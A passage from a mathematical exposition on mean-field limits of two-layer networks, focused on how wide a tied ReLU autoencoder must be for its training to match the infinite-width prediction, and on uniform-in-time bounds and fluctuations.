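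$$\big[F(\theta_i;\hat\rho_N)-F(\bar\theta_i;\bar\rho_N)\big]+\big[F(\bar\theta_i;\bar\rho_N)-F(\bar\theta_i;\rho_t)\big].$$

The second bracket is a sampling error, the difference between the average force from $N$ independent neurons and its expected value. It is of order $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma=1/2$ in the usual case. The first bracket is zero when all partners coincide. If the velocity is Lipschitz with constant $L$, this bracket is at most $L$ times $D(t)$, the largest distance between any two partners. So

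$$\frac{dD}{dt}\le L\,D+C N^{-\gamma},\qquad D(0)=0 .$$

Grönwall's inequality states that such a $D$ can't exceed the solution of the corresponding equation, which gives

$$D(t)\le C N^{-\gamma}\,\frac{e^{Lt}-1}{L}.$$

For a fixed time, each real neuron therefore converges to its independent partner as $N$ grows, which is propagation of chaos.

The sampling error is small because the starting weights are independent and the force between two neurons is bounded. The Lipschitz condition limits how fast an existing gap can widen. Real training also adds noise from the random inputs. If the noise in one gradient has length $\sqrt d$, independent errors of size $\epsilon\sqrt d$ add up over $t/\epsilon$ steps to about $\sqrt{t\epsilon d}$, so the step size has to be well below $1/d$ to keep the total small.

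The required width is at least of order $e^{2Lt}$ when $\gamma=1/2$. This is manageable if $L$ is a moderate constant, but not if $L$ grows with the dimension.

### A bound without the dimension

Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, carried out this argument for networks with a single output. Their neurons compute $a_i\sigma(x;w_i)$, with an output weight $a_i$ and an input vector $w_i$. When training leaves the output weights fixed, the risk of the network up to time $T$ differs from the mean-field risk by at most

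$$C e^{CT}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\log N}+z}{\sqrt N}+\big(\sqrt{d+\log N}+z\big)\sqrt\epsilon\right]$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. The constant $C$ depends on the bounds in the assumptions, but not on $N$ or $d$. If the output weights are trained too, they can grow, and the exponent becomes $CT^3$.

In this bound, the dimension $d$ appears only next to the step size. An earlier bound by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen required $N$ to be much larger than $d$. The improvement comes from the fact that the average of $N$ independent random vectors with mean zero and length at most $C$ has a mean squared length of at most $C^2/N$, in any dimension. For distinguishing two Gaussian clouds, a fixed number of neurons is now enough as $d$ grows, though the number of training examples still grows in proportion to $d$.

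*The merged-staircase property* (2022) extends the bound to training in batches. Averaging the gradient over $b$ examples reduces its noise and allows steps about $b$ times larger, as long as $b$ is below $d$. The total number of examples stays proportional to $d$, and the width again does not need to grow.

These results assume that the activation, the labels and the initial output weights are bounded, and that the functions corresponding to $V$ and $U$ have bounded, Lipschitz gradients. The bounds must also be independent of $d$, since otherwise $C$ would depend on $d$. These assumptions are restrictive even for ordinary ReLU networks. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) still replaces the ReLU neuron with a bounded, smoothed version to apply mean-field theorems.

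### Why the argument fails for autoencoders

A tied neuron's contribution to the output is not bounded, and neither are Gaussian starting weights. This is a nuisance more than an obstacle, because very long weight vectors are rare. The serious problem is the factor $\kappa^2=d$ in the interaction

$$U(\theta,\theta')=d\,\langle\theta,\theta'\rangle\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle\kappa\theta',x\rangle)\big].$$

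An example shows its effect. Take ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length one and Gaussian data with every $\Sigma_i=1$. In high dimension two independent weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, the expectation is about $1/(2\pi)$, and

$$U(\theta,\theta')\approx\frac{d}{2\pi}\,\langle\theta,\theta'\rangle .$$

One neuron thus exerts a force of about $d/(2\pi)$ on another, or 32 for $d=200$. The total force from all the neurons is of order one, because the individual forces have random directions and mostly cancel. If $b=\frac1N\sum_j\theta_j$ is the mean weight vector, this part of the interaction gives every neuron the velocity $-\frac{d}{2\pi}b$.

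If all the real neurons are displaced from their partners by the same small vector $h$, their velocities change by $\frac{d}{2\pi}\|h\|$ in magnitude, so $L$ is at least $d/(2\pi)$. With $L=32$, about the minimum for $d=200$, keeping $e^{Lt}/\sqrt N$ below 1 up to $t=1$ would take $e^{64}\approx6\times10^{27}$ neurons. In the simulation with $d=200$, the strong directions have not reached a gain of one half by $t=1$. Nguyen writes that, in general, a naive adaptation of the earlier proofs would require a width exponential in a power of the dimension.

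### Using the direction of the force

The displacement $h$ in the example changes the velocities by $-\frac{d}{2\pi}h$. The minus sign means the neurons move back toward their partners, at a rate of $d/(2\pi)$. The Lipschitz constant measures only the size of the change, so the bound from Grönwall's inequality grows at the same rate as the displacement actually shrinks.

Nguyen's proof keeps track of the sign. Let $\delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta_i$, and measure the gap by the mean squared distance $\mathcal E=\frac1N\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2$ in place of the largest distance. To first order, the displacements of the other neurons contribute the following to $d\mathcal E/dt$:

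$$-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big\langle\delta_i,\nabla^2_{12}U(\bar\theta_i,\bar\theta_j)\,\delta_j\big\rangle=-2\,\mathbb E_x\Big\|\frac1N\sum_iJ_i(x)\,\delta_i\Big\|^2\le0 .$$

Here $J_i(x)$ is the derivative of neuron $i$'s contribution to the output with respect to its weights, evaluated at $\bar\theta_i$. The sum inside the norm is the change in the network's output caused by the displacements. Gradient descent on the squared error opposes this change, so the term can only reduce $\mathcal E$, and the proof can drop it however large its coefficients are.

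This step depends on training being a gradient flow. In an arbitrary system of interacting particles with the same Lipschitz constant, the cross term could have either sign. Nguyen took inspiration from proofs about vortex methods, which simulate the flow of an ideal fluid by following particles that carry its rotation.

Two kinds of terms remain. A neuron's own displacement changes the force on it through second derivatives of $V$ and of $U$. For a single pair of neurons the second derivative of $U$ can be of order $d$, but here it enters as an average over the independent ideal neurons, and that average is of order one with high probability. The second-order terms have coefficients of order $d/\kappa_*$, where $\kappa_*$ is a lower bound, up to a constant, for the smallest $\Sigma_i$. They are multiplied by $\mathcal E^{3/2}$, so they matter little while $\mathcal E$ is small. Ignoring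 logarithms and the noise from SGD, the result is

$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{dt}\le C\Big[\mathcal E+\frac{d}{\kappa_*}\,\mathcal E^{3/2}+\frac{d^2}{N}\Big],$$

where $d^2/N$ is the squared sampling error for forces of size $d$.

As long as $\sqrt{\mathcal E}\le\kappa_*/d$, the second term is no larger than the first, and Grönwall's inequality applies with an exponent that doesn't depend on $d$. It keeps $\mathcal E$ below a constant times $d^2/N$. If that is less than $(\kappa_*/d)^2$, the gap never reaches the size at which the argument would stop working. This requires

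$$N\gg\frac{d^4}{\kappa_*^2},$$

which is polynomial in $d$ as long as $\kappa_*$ shrinks no faster than a power of $d$. The constants still depend on the training time.

Glasgow and Bruna describe the gap between partners with the same two terms: a per-neuron term that amplifies displacements where the potential is not convex, and an interaction term that damps them. They use this description to obtain bounds that hold for all time, which the next section covers.

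### The conditions on width and step size

For a fixed probability of failure, and up to constants, Nguyen's theorem for the ReLU autoencoder assumes

$$N\gtrsim\frac{d^4}{\kappa_*^2}\,\log^5\!\Big(\frac{NT}{\epsilon}+1\Big),\qquad \epsilon\lesssim\frac{\kappa_*^2}{d^6}.$$

The reconstruction error then stays within about $d\sqrt{\mathcal E}$ of the predicted curve. Since $\mathcal E$ is of order $d^2/N$ when the steps are tiny, an accurate prediction also requires $N\gg d^4$. For bounded activations, the conditions have the same powers of $d$ but no $\kappa_*$, because both variances stay bounded away from zero in that theorem. The number of training examples is $t/\epsilon$, which is polynomial in $d$ and doesn't depend on the width.

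The smallest eigenvalue matters because the ReLU has a kink. The forces depend on the activation only through averages over the data, and averaging smooths the kink. But if a neuron's weight vector points along a direction with almost no variance, turning it slightly can greatly change the neuron's response. The second derivatives of the force can then be as large as $d/\Sigma_d$. If some direction has no variance, the theorem does not apply.

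This looks like a limitation of the proof. In the explicit solution, a direction with tiny variance evolves smoothly and hardly affects the reconstruction error. Nguyen also believes the condition could be relaxed, though not with the present method.

The theorem's conditions are far from practice. At $d=200$, $d^4$ is 1.6 billion. The logarithmic factor multiplies this by another 1.3 million if $N=10{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=20$, and the smallest $\Sigma_i^2$, which is 0.1, multiplies it by ten. The step-size condition involves $d^6$, which is $6.4\times10^{13}$. Yet the simulations with 10,000 neurons and steps of 0.01 match the prediction. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it shows how the number of neurons scales but does not give the number itself. A good match at one value of $d$ does not reveal the correct scaling either, which would require varying $d$ and $N$ together.

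### Sampling neurons from a trained network

A different calculation gives a more realistic idea of the width. Suppose we train a very wide ReLU autoencoder, pick $M$ of its neurons at random, and build a smaller network from them without further training:

$$\hat x_M(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\kappa w_i\,\sigma(\langle\kappa w_i,x\rangle).$$

Nguyen calls this a two-staged process. It needs no retraining because the output under mean-field scaling is an average over neurons, which a random sample of neurons can estimate.

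When the original network is wide enough, the selected neurons are practically independent draws from $\rho_t$. For a fixed input, $\hat x_M$ is then an average of $M$ independent vectors whose mean is the original output $Ax$. Its expected error splits into the original error and a variance:

$$\mathbb E\,\tfrac12\|\hat x_M-x\|^2=\tfrac12\|Ax-x\|^2+\frac1{2M}\Big(\mathbb E\,\big\|\kappa w\,\sigma(\langle\kappa w,x\rangle)\big\|^2-\|Ax\|^2\Big).$$

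Along principal direction $i$, the vector $\kappa w$ has a Gaussian component of variance $r_i^2$. In high dimension its squared length is close to $\sum_ir_i^2$ and almost independent of the neuron's input $\langle\kappa w,x\rangle$. That input has variance $\sum_ir_i^2x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the component of $x$ along direction $i$, and the ReLU passes half of the mean square. The last term, $\|Ax\|^2$, is smaller by a factor of order $d$ when many directions are active. Averaging over the data, where $x_i^2$ has mean $\Sigma_i^2/d$, gives the added error

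$$\frac1{4Md}\sum_{i=1}^dr_i^2\sum_{i=1}^dr_i^2\Sigma_i^2=\frac1{4\mu d^2}\sum_{i=1}^dr_i^2\sum_{i=1}^dr_i^2\Sigma_i^2,\qquad \mu=\frac Md .$$

Nguyen proved this formula in the limit where first $N\to\infty$ and $\epsilon\to0$, and then $M$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio.

The first sum measures the total length of the weight vectors, including components along directions where the data hardly vary. These components cancel in a very wide network but appear as noise in the output of a small one. The second sum measures how strongly the neurons respond to the data.

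The earlier simulation with $d=500$ and $\lambda=0.4$, which has 50 strong directions and 450 weak ones, shows the consequence. For a sample of $M=200$ neurons, the formula gives:

| Time $t$ | Error of the original network | Error added by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 3.51 |
| 0.43 | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.157 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Limit | 0.066 | 0.008 |

At $t=0.43$, when the full network reconstructs its input best, a sample of 200 of its neurons has a much larger error than an output of zero, whose error is 0.12. By the end of training, the penalty has removed the weak directions from the weights, which also removes most of the noise, so sampling 200 neurons adds only 0.008 to the error. Nguyen also found in the simulation that sampling added negligible error at this point, even though the sample has fewer neurons than the input has coordinates.

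More generally, if the penalty leaves $d_0$ directions of equal variance with the same nonzero gain $g$, the added error is $2g^2d_0/M$ times half the variance in these directions. The number of sampled neurons $M$ must therefore be much larger than $d_0$, but it need not be much larger than $d$.

Without a penalty, all the gains tend to 1 and the added error tends to

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^d\Sigma_i^2 .$$

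This is $2d/M$ times the error of an output of zero, so a random sample of $2d$ neurons from a network that copies perfectly is no better than always outputting zero. To reproduce the data with a small relative error, the sample needs $M\gg d$, however unevenly the variance is distributed. If only the absolute error matters, $M\gg\sum_i\Sigma_i^2$ is enough, and this sum can be much smaller than $d$ when a few directions account for most of the variance.

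### How wide the network should have to be

Nguyen conjectures that $N\gg d$ is sufficient in general. Nguyen also makes a bolder conjecture, that $N\gg d_{\text{eff}}$ is necessary and, in special circumstances, also sufficient. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of principal directions that carry most of the variance. It is at most of order $d$ and can be much smaller, but Nguyen gives no formula for it.

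The sampling formula implies that even if we knew $\rho_t$ exactly, we would have to draw many more than $d_{\text{eff}}$ neurons from it to get a small error. A network that has to find $\rho_t$ by training probably needs at least as many.

This is suggestive but not conclusive, because trained neurons are not independent draws. They respond to a shared error and can correct for one another. A random sample of $2d$ neurons would reconstruct inputs too poorly to be useful, but a tied ReLU network with $2d$ neurons can copy every input exactly if its weight vectors are $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$ times each coordinate unit vector.

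At the start of training, however, the neurons are independent, so the sampling formula applies to the network itself with $M=N$. For $r_0=\sqrt2$ and no penalty, the mean-field limit has zero error at all times, while a finite network starts with an error of about $\frac1N\sum_i\Sigma_i^2$. With this initialization, the approximation holds from the start only if $N$ is large compared with $\sum_i\Sigma_i^2$. Even with 10,000 neurons, in the example with $d=500$ and $r_0=2.2$, the formula gives an initial error of 0.31 for the finite network, compared with 0.242 in the limit.

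When the initial weights are small, the sampling error at the start is negligible, but a narrow network fails later. With fewer neurons than coordinates, it can't do better than PCA with $N$ directions. If every $\Sigma_i=1$, the error of PCA is

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac Nd\Big)\qquad\text{for }N<d .$$

Without a penalty, the mean-field error falls toward zero over a time that doesn't depend on $d$, but a network with a fixed number of neurons can't match this as $d$ grows. The dimension-free result of Mei and colleagues therefore can't carry over to this autoencoder, which has $d$ outputs instead of one. These two arguments show that the width has to grow with the number of directions that matter. They don't determine whether, with small initial weights, the width must be a large multiple of that number or only slightly more.

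For sufficiency, the case rests on the damping. A set of $N\gg d$ independent ideal neurons approximates the limit well, and the part of the interaction with the largest coefficients pulls the real neurons toward outputs like theirs. Nguyen's proof discards this pull and so overestimates the gap. In the earlier example, let $\bar b$ be the mean weight vector of the ideal neurons, which has length about $1/\sqrt N$. Considering only the interaction in that example, the mean displacement $h$ of the real neurons obeys

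$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\frac d{2\pi}\,(h+\bar b),$$

so $h$ settles near $-\bar b$. The sampling error in the velocity is of order $d/\sqrt N$, but it produces a displacement of only $1/\sqrt N$, because the restoring force is just as strong. A proof that used the damping throughout might therefore avoid several of the powers of $d$. It would also have to control the second-order terms, for which the sign gives no help.

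The simulation with $d=200$ is consistent with this. It uses 10,000 neurons, 50 times the dimension. Drawing that many neurons independently from the final distribution would give an error of about 0.009, compared with 0.23 for an output of zero.

Both conjectures appear to remain open for tied autoencoders. The 2026 theorem of Glasgow and Bruna requires a number of neurons only polynomial in $d$ and the inverse of the target loss, if the mean-field loss falls fast enough. But it covers single-output networks and relies on regularity bounds for the neurons, so it does not settle how wide a tied autoencoder must be.

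## How long the approximation holds, and how large the fluctuations are

Nguyen's theorems cover a fixed training time and require a width that depends on it. In the basic coupling argument, the bound on the gap between a finite network and its limit grows like $e^{Lt}/\sqrt N$, so it becomes useless once $t$ passes about $\ln N/(2L)$. Keeping the bound useful for ten times as long requires raising the width to the tenth power. In the simulation with $d=200$, the weak directions reach a gain of one half only at $t\approx19.5$. Even if $L$ were only 1, keeping the bound below 1 until then would take $e^{39}\approx9\times10^{16}$ neurons. At any fixed width the bound keeps growing with training time, so it can't be used to determine where training ends.

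### The order of the two limits

The explicit solutions describe what happens when $N$ goes to infinity first and $t$ afterwards. In practice people fix the width and train for a long time, which is the opposite order. The two orders can give different answers. Suppose some quantity $y$ is zero in the infinite-width limit because of a symmetry, but starts at $1/\sqrt N$ in a finite network and obeys

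$$\frac{dy}{dt}=y-y^3,\qquad y(0)=\frac1{\sqrt N}.$$

At any fixed time, $y(t)$ goes to 0 as $N$ grows, but for any fixed $N$ it goes to 1 as $t$ grows. It escapes from zero after a time of about $\frac12\ln N$, which is only 4.6 for $N=10{,}000$. The exponential bound is accurate in this example.

With exact gradients and small enough steps, gradient descent never increases the finite network's loss, a guarantee that a general system lacks. So if the mean-field loss goes to zero, we can pick a time $T$ at which it is already small, and then a width at which the finite network is still close to the limit at time $T$. The finite network's loss then stays small after $T$. This result is only theoretical, because the coupling argument requires a width of order $e^{2LT}$. There are three known ways to avoid this exponential dependence on $T$.

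### Adding noise

The first is to add independent Gaussian noise to every neuron at every step. In the infinite-width limit this gives the mean-field Langevin dynamics,

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\mathrm{div}\big(\rho_t\nabla[V+W(\cdot\,;\rho_t)+\tau\ln\rho_t]\big),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the noise. Noise makes neurons forget where they have been, so old errors fade instead of accumulating.

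How fast they forget depends on a log-Sobolev inequality. For a given $\rho$, let $\pi$ be the distribution proportional to $e^{-(V+W)/\tau}$, in which neurons would settle if the potential stayed fixed. The inequality holds with constant $\alpha>0$ if every distribution $\mu$ satisfies

$$\int\ln\frac{\mu}{\pi}\,d\mu\ \le\ \frac1{2\alpha}\int\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{\mu}{\pi}\Big\|^2d\mu .$$

If a single $\alpha$ works for all $\rho$, the dynamics converge at a rate of at least $2\alpha\tau$. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that exponential convergence rates for these dynamics commonly rely on such uniform assumptions.

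The assumption also keeps the error from using $N$ neurons of order $1/N$, uniformly in time. Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved this in 2022, according to Glasgow and Bruna. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that is uniform in time for training with momentum. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) describes the best possible rate as still an open question.

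Weak noise can make the constant $\alpha$ exponentially small. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) bounds $\alpha$ in a standard way, with the Holley–Stroock principle, which states that multiplying a reference distribution by $e^{-\psi}$ reduces its constant by at most a factor of $e^{\max\psi-\min\psi}$. Here $\psi$ is the potential divided by $\tau$, so this factor can grow exponentially in $1/\tau$. A neuron takes a time of about $e^{h/\tau}$ to cross a barrier of height $h$. High-dimensional problems, as with Mei and colleagues' noisy SGD, need weak noise. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) conclude in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that the assumption moves the exponential from the error bound to the running time.

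For the tied ReLU autoencoder, the uniform assumption fails outright in the interesting cases. When the output is zero, the potential along principal direction $i$ is $(\lambda-\frac12\Sigma_i^2)u^2$, where $u$ is the neuron's component along it. If $\Sigma_i^2>2\lambda$, this is a hill without a bottom, and the distribution $\pi$ does not exist. A quadratic penalty strong enough to prevent this would suppress every direction in the noiseless network. The noisy mean-field equation still has a simple solution, because the potential stays quadratic. The gain obeys the earlier equation with one extra term:

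$$\frac{dg_i}{dt}=2g_i(\eta_i-\Sigma_i^2g_i)+d\tau .$$

Without a penalty, and for weak noise, it ends near $1+d\tau/(2\Sigma_i^2)$. For $d=200$ and $\Sigma_i^2=0.1$, the temperature $\tau$ must be below about $10^{-4}$ to keep this overshoot below 0.1.

### Following each neuron's own sensitivity

Glasgow and colleagues keep the noiseless dynamics and replace the worst-case constant $L$ with the actual sensitivity of each neuron along its path. Their main example is a single-index model, in which the target $\sigma(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$ depends on one hidden direction $w^*$. The neurons are unit vectors, and most start nearly perpendicular to $w^*$, with an alignment $a$ of about $1/\sqrt d$. The information exponent $k$ is the lowest degree in the expansion of $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials. Up to constants, the alignment starts to grow according to

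$$\frac{da}{dt}=a^{k-1}.$$

For $k>2$ the escape takes a time of order $d^{(k-2)/2}$, so a bound that is exponential in time is also exponential in a power of $d$. But a small error in $a$ grows in proportion to the velocity $a^{k-1}$, which increases by a factor of only about $d^{(k-1)/2}$ over the whole escape. For example, with $k=4$ and $d=100$, the alignment takes a time of 48 to grow from 0.1 to 0.5. A bound that uses the velocity's largest slope, 0.75, for the whole period allows the error to grow by a factor of $e^{36}\approx4\times10^{15}$, but the error actually grows by a factor of $5^3=125$.

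Interactions between neurons complicate this, because an error could grow while one neuron escapes, pass to a second neuron through the shared output, and grow again when the second neuron escapes. Repeated many times, this could produce exponential growth even if no single neuron amplifies the error by more than a polynomial factor. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out when the average sensitivity of neurons still far from the target is at most of order $1/T$, where $T$ is the training time. They verify this condition for single-index models with an even activation and $k\ge4$.

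Their theorem was the first to show that polynomially many neurons suffice for times longer than $\log d$. The polynomial is of very high degree, since the single-index result assumes $N\ge d^{13k}$ and at least $d^{11k}$ training samples. The general theorem also requires the potential to be strongly convex around each target neuron, which is possible only if the target consists of separate points in weight space. It does not apply to a trained ReLU autoencoder, because the weights end up with a Gaussian distribution and, without a penalty, the final potential is flat.

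### Using the decay of the loss

Glasgow and Bruna dropped the convexity condition and asked instead how fast the mean-field loss falls. Let $\delta_i$ again be the displacement of a real neuron from its ideal partner. It obeys

$$\frac{d\delta_i}{dt}=D_i\delta_i-\frac1N\sum_jH_{ij}\delta_j-b_i+e_i .$$

- $D_i$ is the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. It amplifies displacements where the potential $V+W$ curves downward.
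- $H_{ij}=\nabla^2_{12}U$ gives the interaction term, which damps displacements as in Nguyen's proof.
- $b_i$ is the sampling error in the force from $N$ independent ideal neurons. Its size is about $\sqrt{d/N}$, and it settles to a constant as the neurons come to rest.
- $e_i$ collects the errors from a finite training set and finite steps, along with products of small quantities such as squared displacements.

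Write $\ell(t)$ for the mean-field excess loss, the expected squared error above that of the best possible prediction. The potential $V+W$ is an average over the data of the current error times the neuron's output. Its second derivative is therefore small when the error is small, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\|D_i\|\le C\sqrt{\ell(t)}$. The total amplification over all time is then at most $e^{C\Lambda}$, with

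$$\Lambda=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ell(t)}\,dt .$$

If $\Lambda$ is finite, displacements grow at most linearly in time, because $b_i$ keeps pushing.

Linear growth is still unbounded, but the output can stay accurate while the weights drift. Consider a single mode $X$ with damping $h$ and a constant push $b$, so that $dX/dt=-hX+b$. The push comes from an error in the output, so it is weak where the output is insensitive to $X$, with $b\le\sqrt h\,s$ and $s$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. The displacement can approach $s/\sqrt h$, which is very large when $h$ is very small, but its effect on the output is $\sqrt h\,X$, which never exceeds $s$. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound the distance between outputs, which is a weaker property than closeness of the neurons.

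The squared displacements in $e_i$ limit this argument to times up to about $N^{1/6}$. After that, the safeguard takes over. The finite network's loss cannot rise, the mean-field loss is small, and two outputs close to the same target are close to each other. If $\ell(t)$ falls at least as fast as $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$, the result is

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\ \mathbb E\,\big|f_N(x,t)-f(x,t)\big|^2\ \lesssim\ \Big(\frac dN\Big)^{\min(c,6)/6},$$

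where $f_N$ and $f$ are the outputs of the finite and infinite networks. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides logarithms and a constant exponential in $\Lambda$. The exponent $c/6$ is what remains of the loss at time $N^{1/6}$. For $c\ge6$ the rate is $1/N$, as good as for independent neurons. If $\Lambda$ is finite and nothing more is known, their proof gives $(d/N)^{1/3}$. A slow start lasting a time of order $\log d$ does no serious harm, since it only adds a power of $d$.

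Training on $n$ fixed inputs with full-gradient steps of size $\epsilon$ introduces further errors into the same equation. Together they add about $(d/n)^{1/4}+\sqrt\epsilon$ to the squared output gap, again at all times.

Glasgow and Bruna tested whether real losses fall fast enough by training ReLU networks with 32,768 neurons up to $t=512$, on targets that depend on one input coordinate. They varied the smoothness of the target and tracked the integral of $\sqrt{\ell}$. With $d=2$, the integral kept growing for the roughest target but levelled off for the smoother ones, while with $d=128$ it levelled off for all of them. These networks fall outside the theorem's assumptions because they use the ReLU and train both layers. In separate low-dimensional simulations, a singular target distribution violated the condition even though the mean-field loss converged. Glasgow and Bruna note that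 many practical tasks have losses that fall more slowly than $t^{-2}$.

### The ReLU autoencoder as a test case

The explicit solution for the unpenalised ReLU autoencoder lets us compute $\Lambda$. What follows is a calculation and not a published theorem. The excess loss is twice the reconstruction error,

$$\ell(t)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\Sigma_i^2\big(1-g_i(t)\big)^2,$$

and each term eventually decays like $e^{-4\Sigma_i^2t}$. The equation for the gain, $dg_i/dt=2\Sigma_i^2g_i(1-g_i)$, gives

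$$\int_0^\infty(1-g_i)\,dt=\int_{g_0}^1\frac{dg}{2\Sigma_i^2\,g}=\frac{\ln(1/g_0)}{2\Sigma_i^2}$$

for an initial gain $g_0<1$. Since $\sqrt\ell$ is at least as large as the contribution of any one direction and at most their sum,

$$\max_i\frac{\ln(1/g_0)}{2\sqrt d\,\Sigma_i}\ \le\ \Lambda\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/g_0)}{2\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac1{\Sigma_i}.$$

So $\Lambda$ is finite, but it can grow like the inverse of the smallest $\Sigma_i$. For the data with 60 strong and 140 weak directions and $g_0=0.02$, treating each group as a unit gives $\Lambda$ between 5.2 and 6.1. Even at these values, the factor $e^{10C\Lambda}$ in the bound with rate $d/N$, where $C\ge1$, is more than $10^{22}$.

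Most of this factor comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. In the autoencoder we know $D_i$ exactly: along direction $k$ it multiplies a displacement by $\Sigma_k^2(1-g_k)$. Integrating over all time gives $\frac12\ln(1/g_0)$, so this term amplifies a displacement by a total factor of

$$\frac1{\sqrt{g_0}}=\frac{\sqrt2}{r_0},$$

or about 7 for $r_0=0.2$. The factor is the same in every direction, however small its variance, because weak directions amplify errors slowly over a longer time. This makes it plausible that the mean-field description of the autoencoder remains accurate at all times with far fewer neurons than the general bound requires.

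Several of the theorem's assumptions are obstacles to a proof. It covers only networks with one output number. This may be the easiest gap to close, since Glasgow and Bruna show that their argument depends only on the kernel $K$, which $U$ could replace. But they require $K(\theta,\theta)$ to grow no faster than $\|\theta\|^2$, and $U(\theta,\theta)$ grows like $\|\theta\|^4$. For networks with trained output weights, which have the same difficulty, they sketch an argument that a finite $\Lambda$ keeps the weights bounded, but they have not checked all the details. The factor $d$ in $U$ is more serious, because it would enter $C$ and therefore the exponent. Gaussian starting weights violate the assumption of a bounded start, and they also let neurons lie arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the kink of the ReLU a problem. Finally, Nguyen's SGD uses a fresh input at each step, whereas the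 theorem is about full gradients on a fixed training set.

With a penalty, the reconstruction error stays positive, so $\Lambda$ is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. The direct calculation still gives the total amplification along a direction that survives the penalty, which is $\sqrt{g_i(\infty)/g_0}$.

### Fluctuations around the limit

An upper bound on the gap does not give its typical size or distribution. Central limit theorems do, by magnifying the difference between the finite and the limiting neuron distribution:

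$$\zeta^N_t=\sqrt N\,(\hat\rho_N(t)-\rho_t).$$

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved in a second 2018 paper that these fluctuations converge to a limiting random process. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty In Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that in their setting this process is Gaussian with mean zero, and derived its covariance. The output of a wide network is therefore approximately the mean-field output plus a Gaussian error of size $1/\sqrt N$. Descours and colleagues propose using the covariance formula to estimate the uncertainty of a prediction without training many networks.

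The variance has two parts, one from the random starting weights and one from the random training inputs. Both are of order $1/N$ because these theorems use a step size proportional to $1/N$. If the step size shrinks faster than that, the part from the training inputs becomes negligible. Averaging gradients over a batch also reduces this part.

To calculate the first part for some average over the neurons at time $t$, one works backward. The result is a function of the starting position, which measures how much a neuron placed there would change the later average, including its effect on all the other neurons. The one-dimensional linear autoencoder shows this in closed form. The average of interest is $m(t)$, the mean squared weight, and under exact gradient flow a small change in $m(0)$ changes it by a factor of

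$$\frac{m(t)(1-m(t))}{m(0)(1-m(0))}.$$

With Gaussian starting weights and $m(0)=0.1$, the standard deviation of $m(t)$ therefore peaks at about $0.39/\sqrt N$, when $m$ passes 0.5.

Quantities such as the loss are not linear in the neuron distribution. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, extend the central limit theorem to any finite set of quantities that are differentiable with respect to the distribution in a suitable function space. To first order, the fluctuation of each quantity is its derivative applied to the fluctuation of the distribution. In the example, the error $\frac12(1-m)^2$ has derivative $-(1-m)$, so its standard deviation is about $0.2/\sqrt N$ at $m=0.5$.

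At perfect reconstruction this derivative is zero. The fluctuation of order $1/\sqrt N$ then disappears from the error, leaving a remainder of order $1/N$. For the same reason, sampling $M$ neurons from a fully trained, unpenalised ReLU network added an error of order $1/M$ rather than $1/\sqrt M$.

Both 2026 papers assume that the network has a single output and that each neuron's response and all its derivatives are bounded. The tied autoencoder satisfies neither condition, so support for its $1/\sqrt N$ law comes from such direct calculations.

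The order of limits also matters for fluctuations. Glasgow and Bruna describe a 2020 result by Zhengdao Chen and colleagues, who let $N$ go to infinity first and then showed that the rescaled squared output error, averaged over time, stays bounded if the loss falls like $t^{-4}$. Taking the width to infinity first removes the squared displacements from the problem, but it leaves unknown how wide the network has to be. The bound may also depend on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the damping term, which can shrink as the dimension or the number of training examples grows.

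## Wide encoders and decoders joined by a narrow bottleneck

Nguyen's autoencoder has more neurons than the input has coordinates, so nothing forces it to compress. Without a penalty, training only multiplies its initial random hidden activities by a constant. In *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes*, Das, Esser and colleagues (2026) object to the whole overcomplete setting for this reason. They argue that a code with more dimensions than the input can degenerate into a trivial embedding, and that theories of such networks describe the map from input to output instead of the code.

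The objection is right about the unpenalised network. With a penalty, the code discards the weak principal directions, but PCA finds the same directions much more easily. Networks with only a few hidden neurons have to compress, and *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* presents that case as complementary to Nguyen's. However, these networks have no wide layer to average over. Das and colleagues keep the wide layers and put the bottleneck between them.

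### One number between two wide layers

Their encoder has $N$ neurons. Each is a pair $w=(w_1,w_2)$ of an input vector and a single output weight, and together they produce one latent number,

$$\alpha(x)=\int w_2\,\sigma(\langle w_1,x\rangle)\,\rho^{\text{enc}}(dw).$$

The decoder has $N$ neurons of its own, $u=(u_1,u_2)$. Here $u_2$ multiplies the latent number and $u_1$ is a vector of $d$ output weights:

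$$\hat x=g(\alpha(x)),\qquad g(\alpha)=\int u_1\,\sigma(u_2\alpha)\,\rho^{\text{dec}}(du).$$

In the finite network, both integrals are averages over $N$ neurons. The encoder and decoder do not share weights. As $\alpha$ varies, $g(\alpha)$ traces a curve in the $d$-dimensional input space, and every reconstruction lies on this curve.

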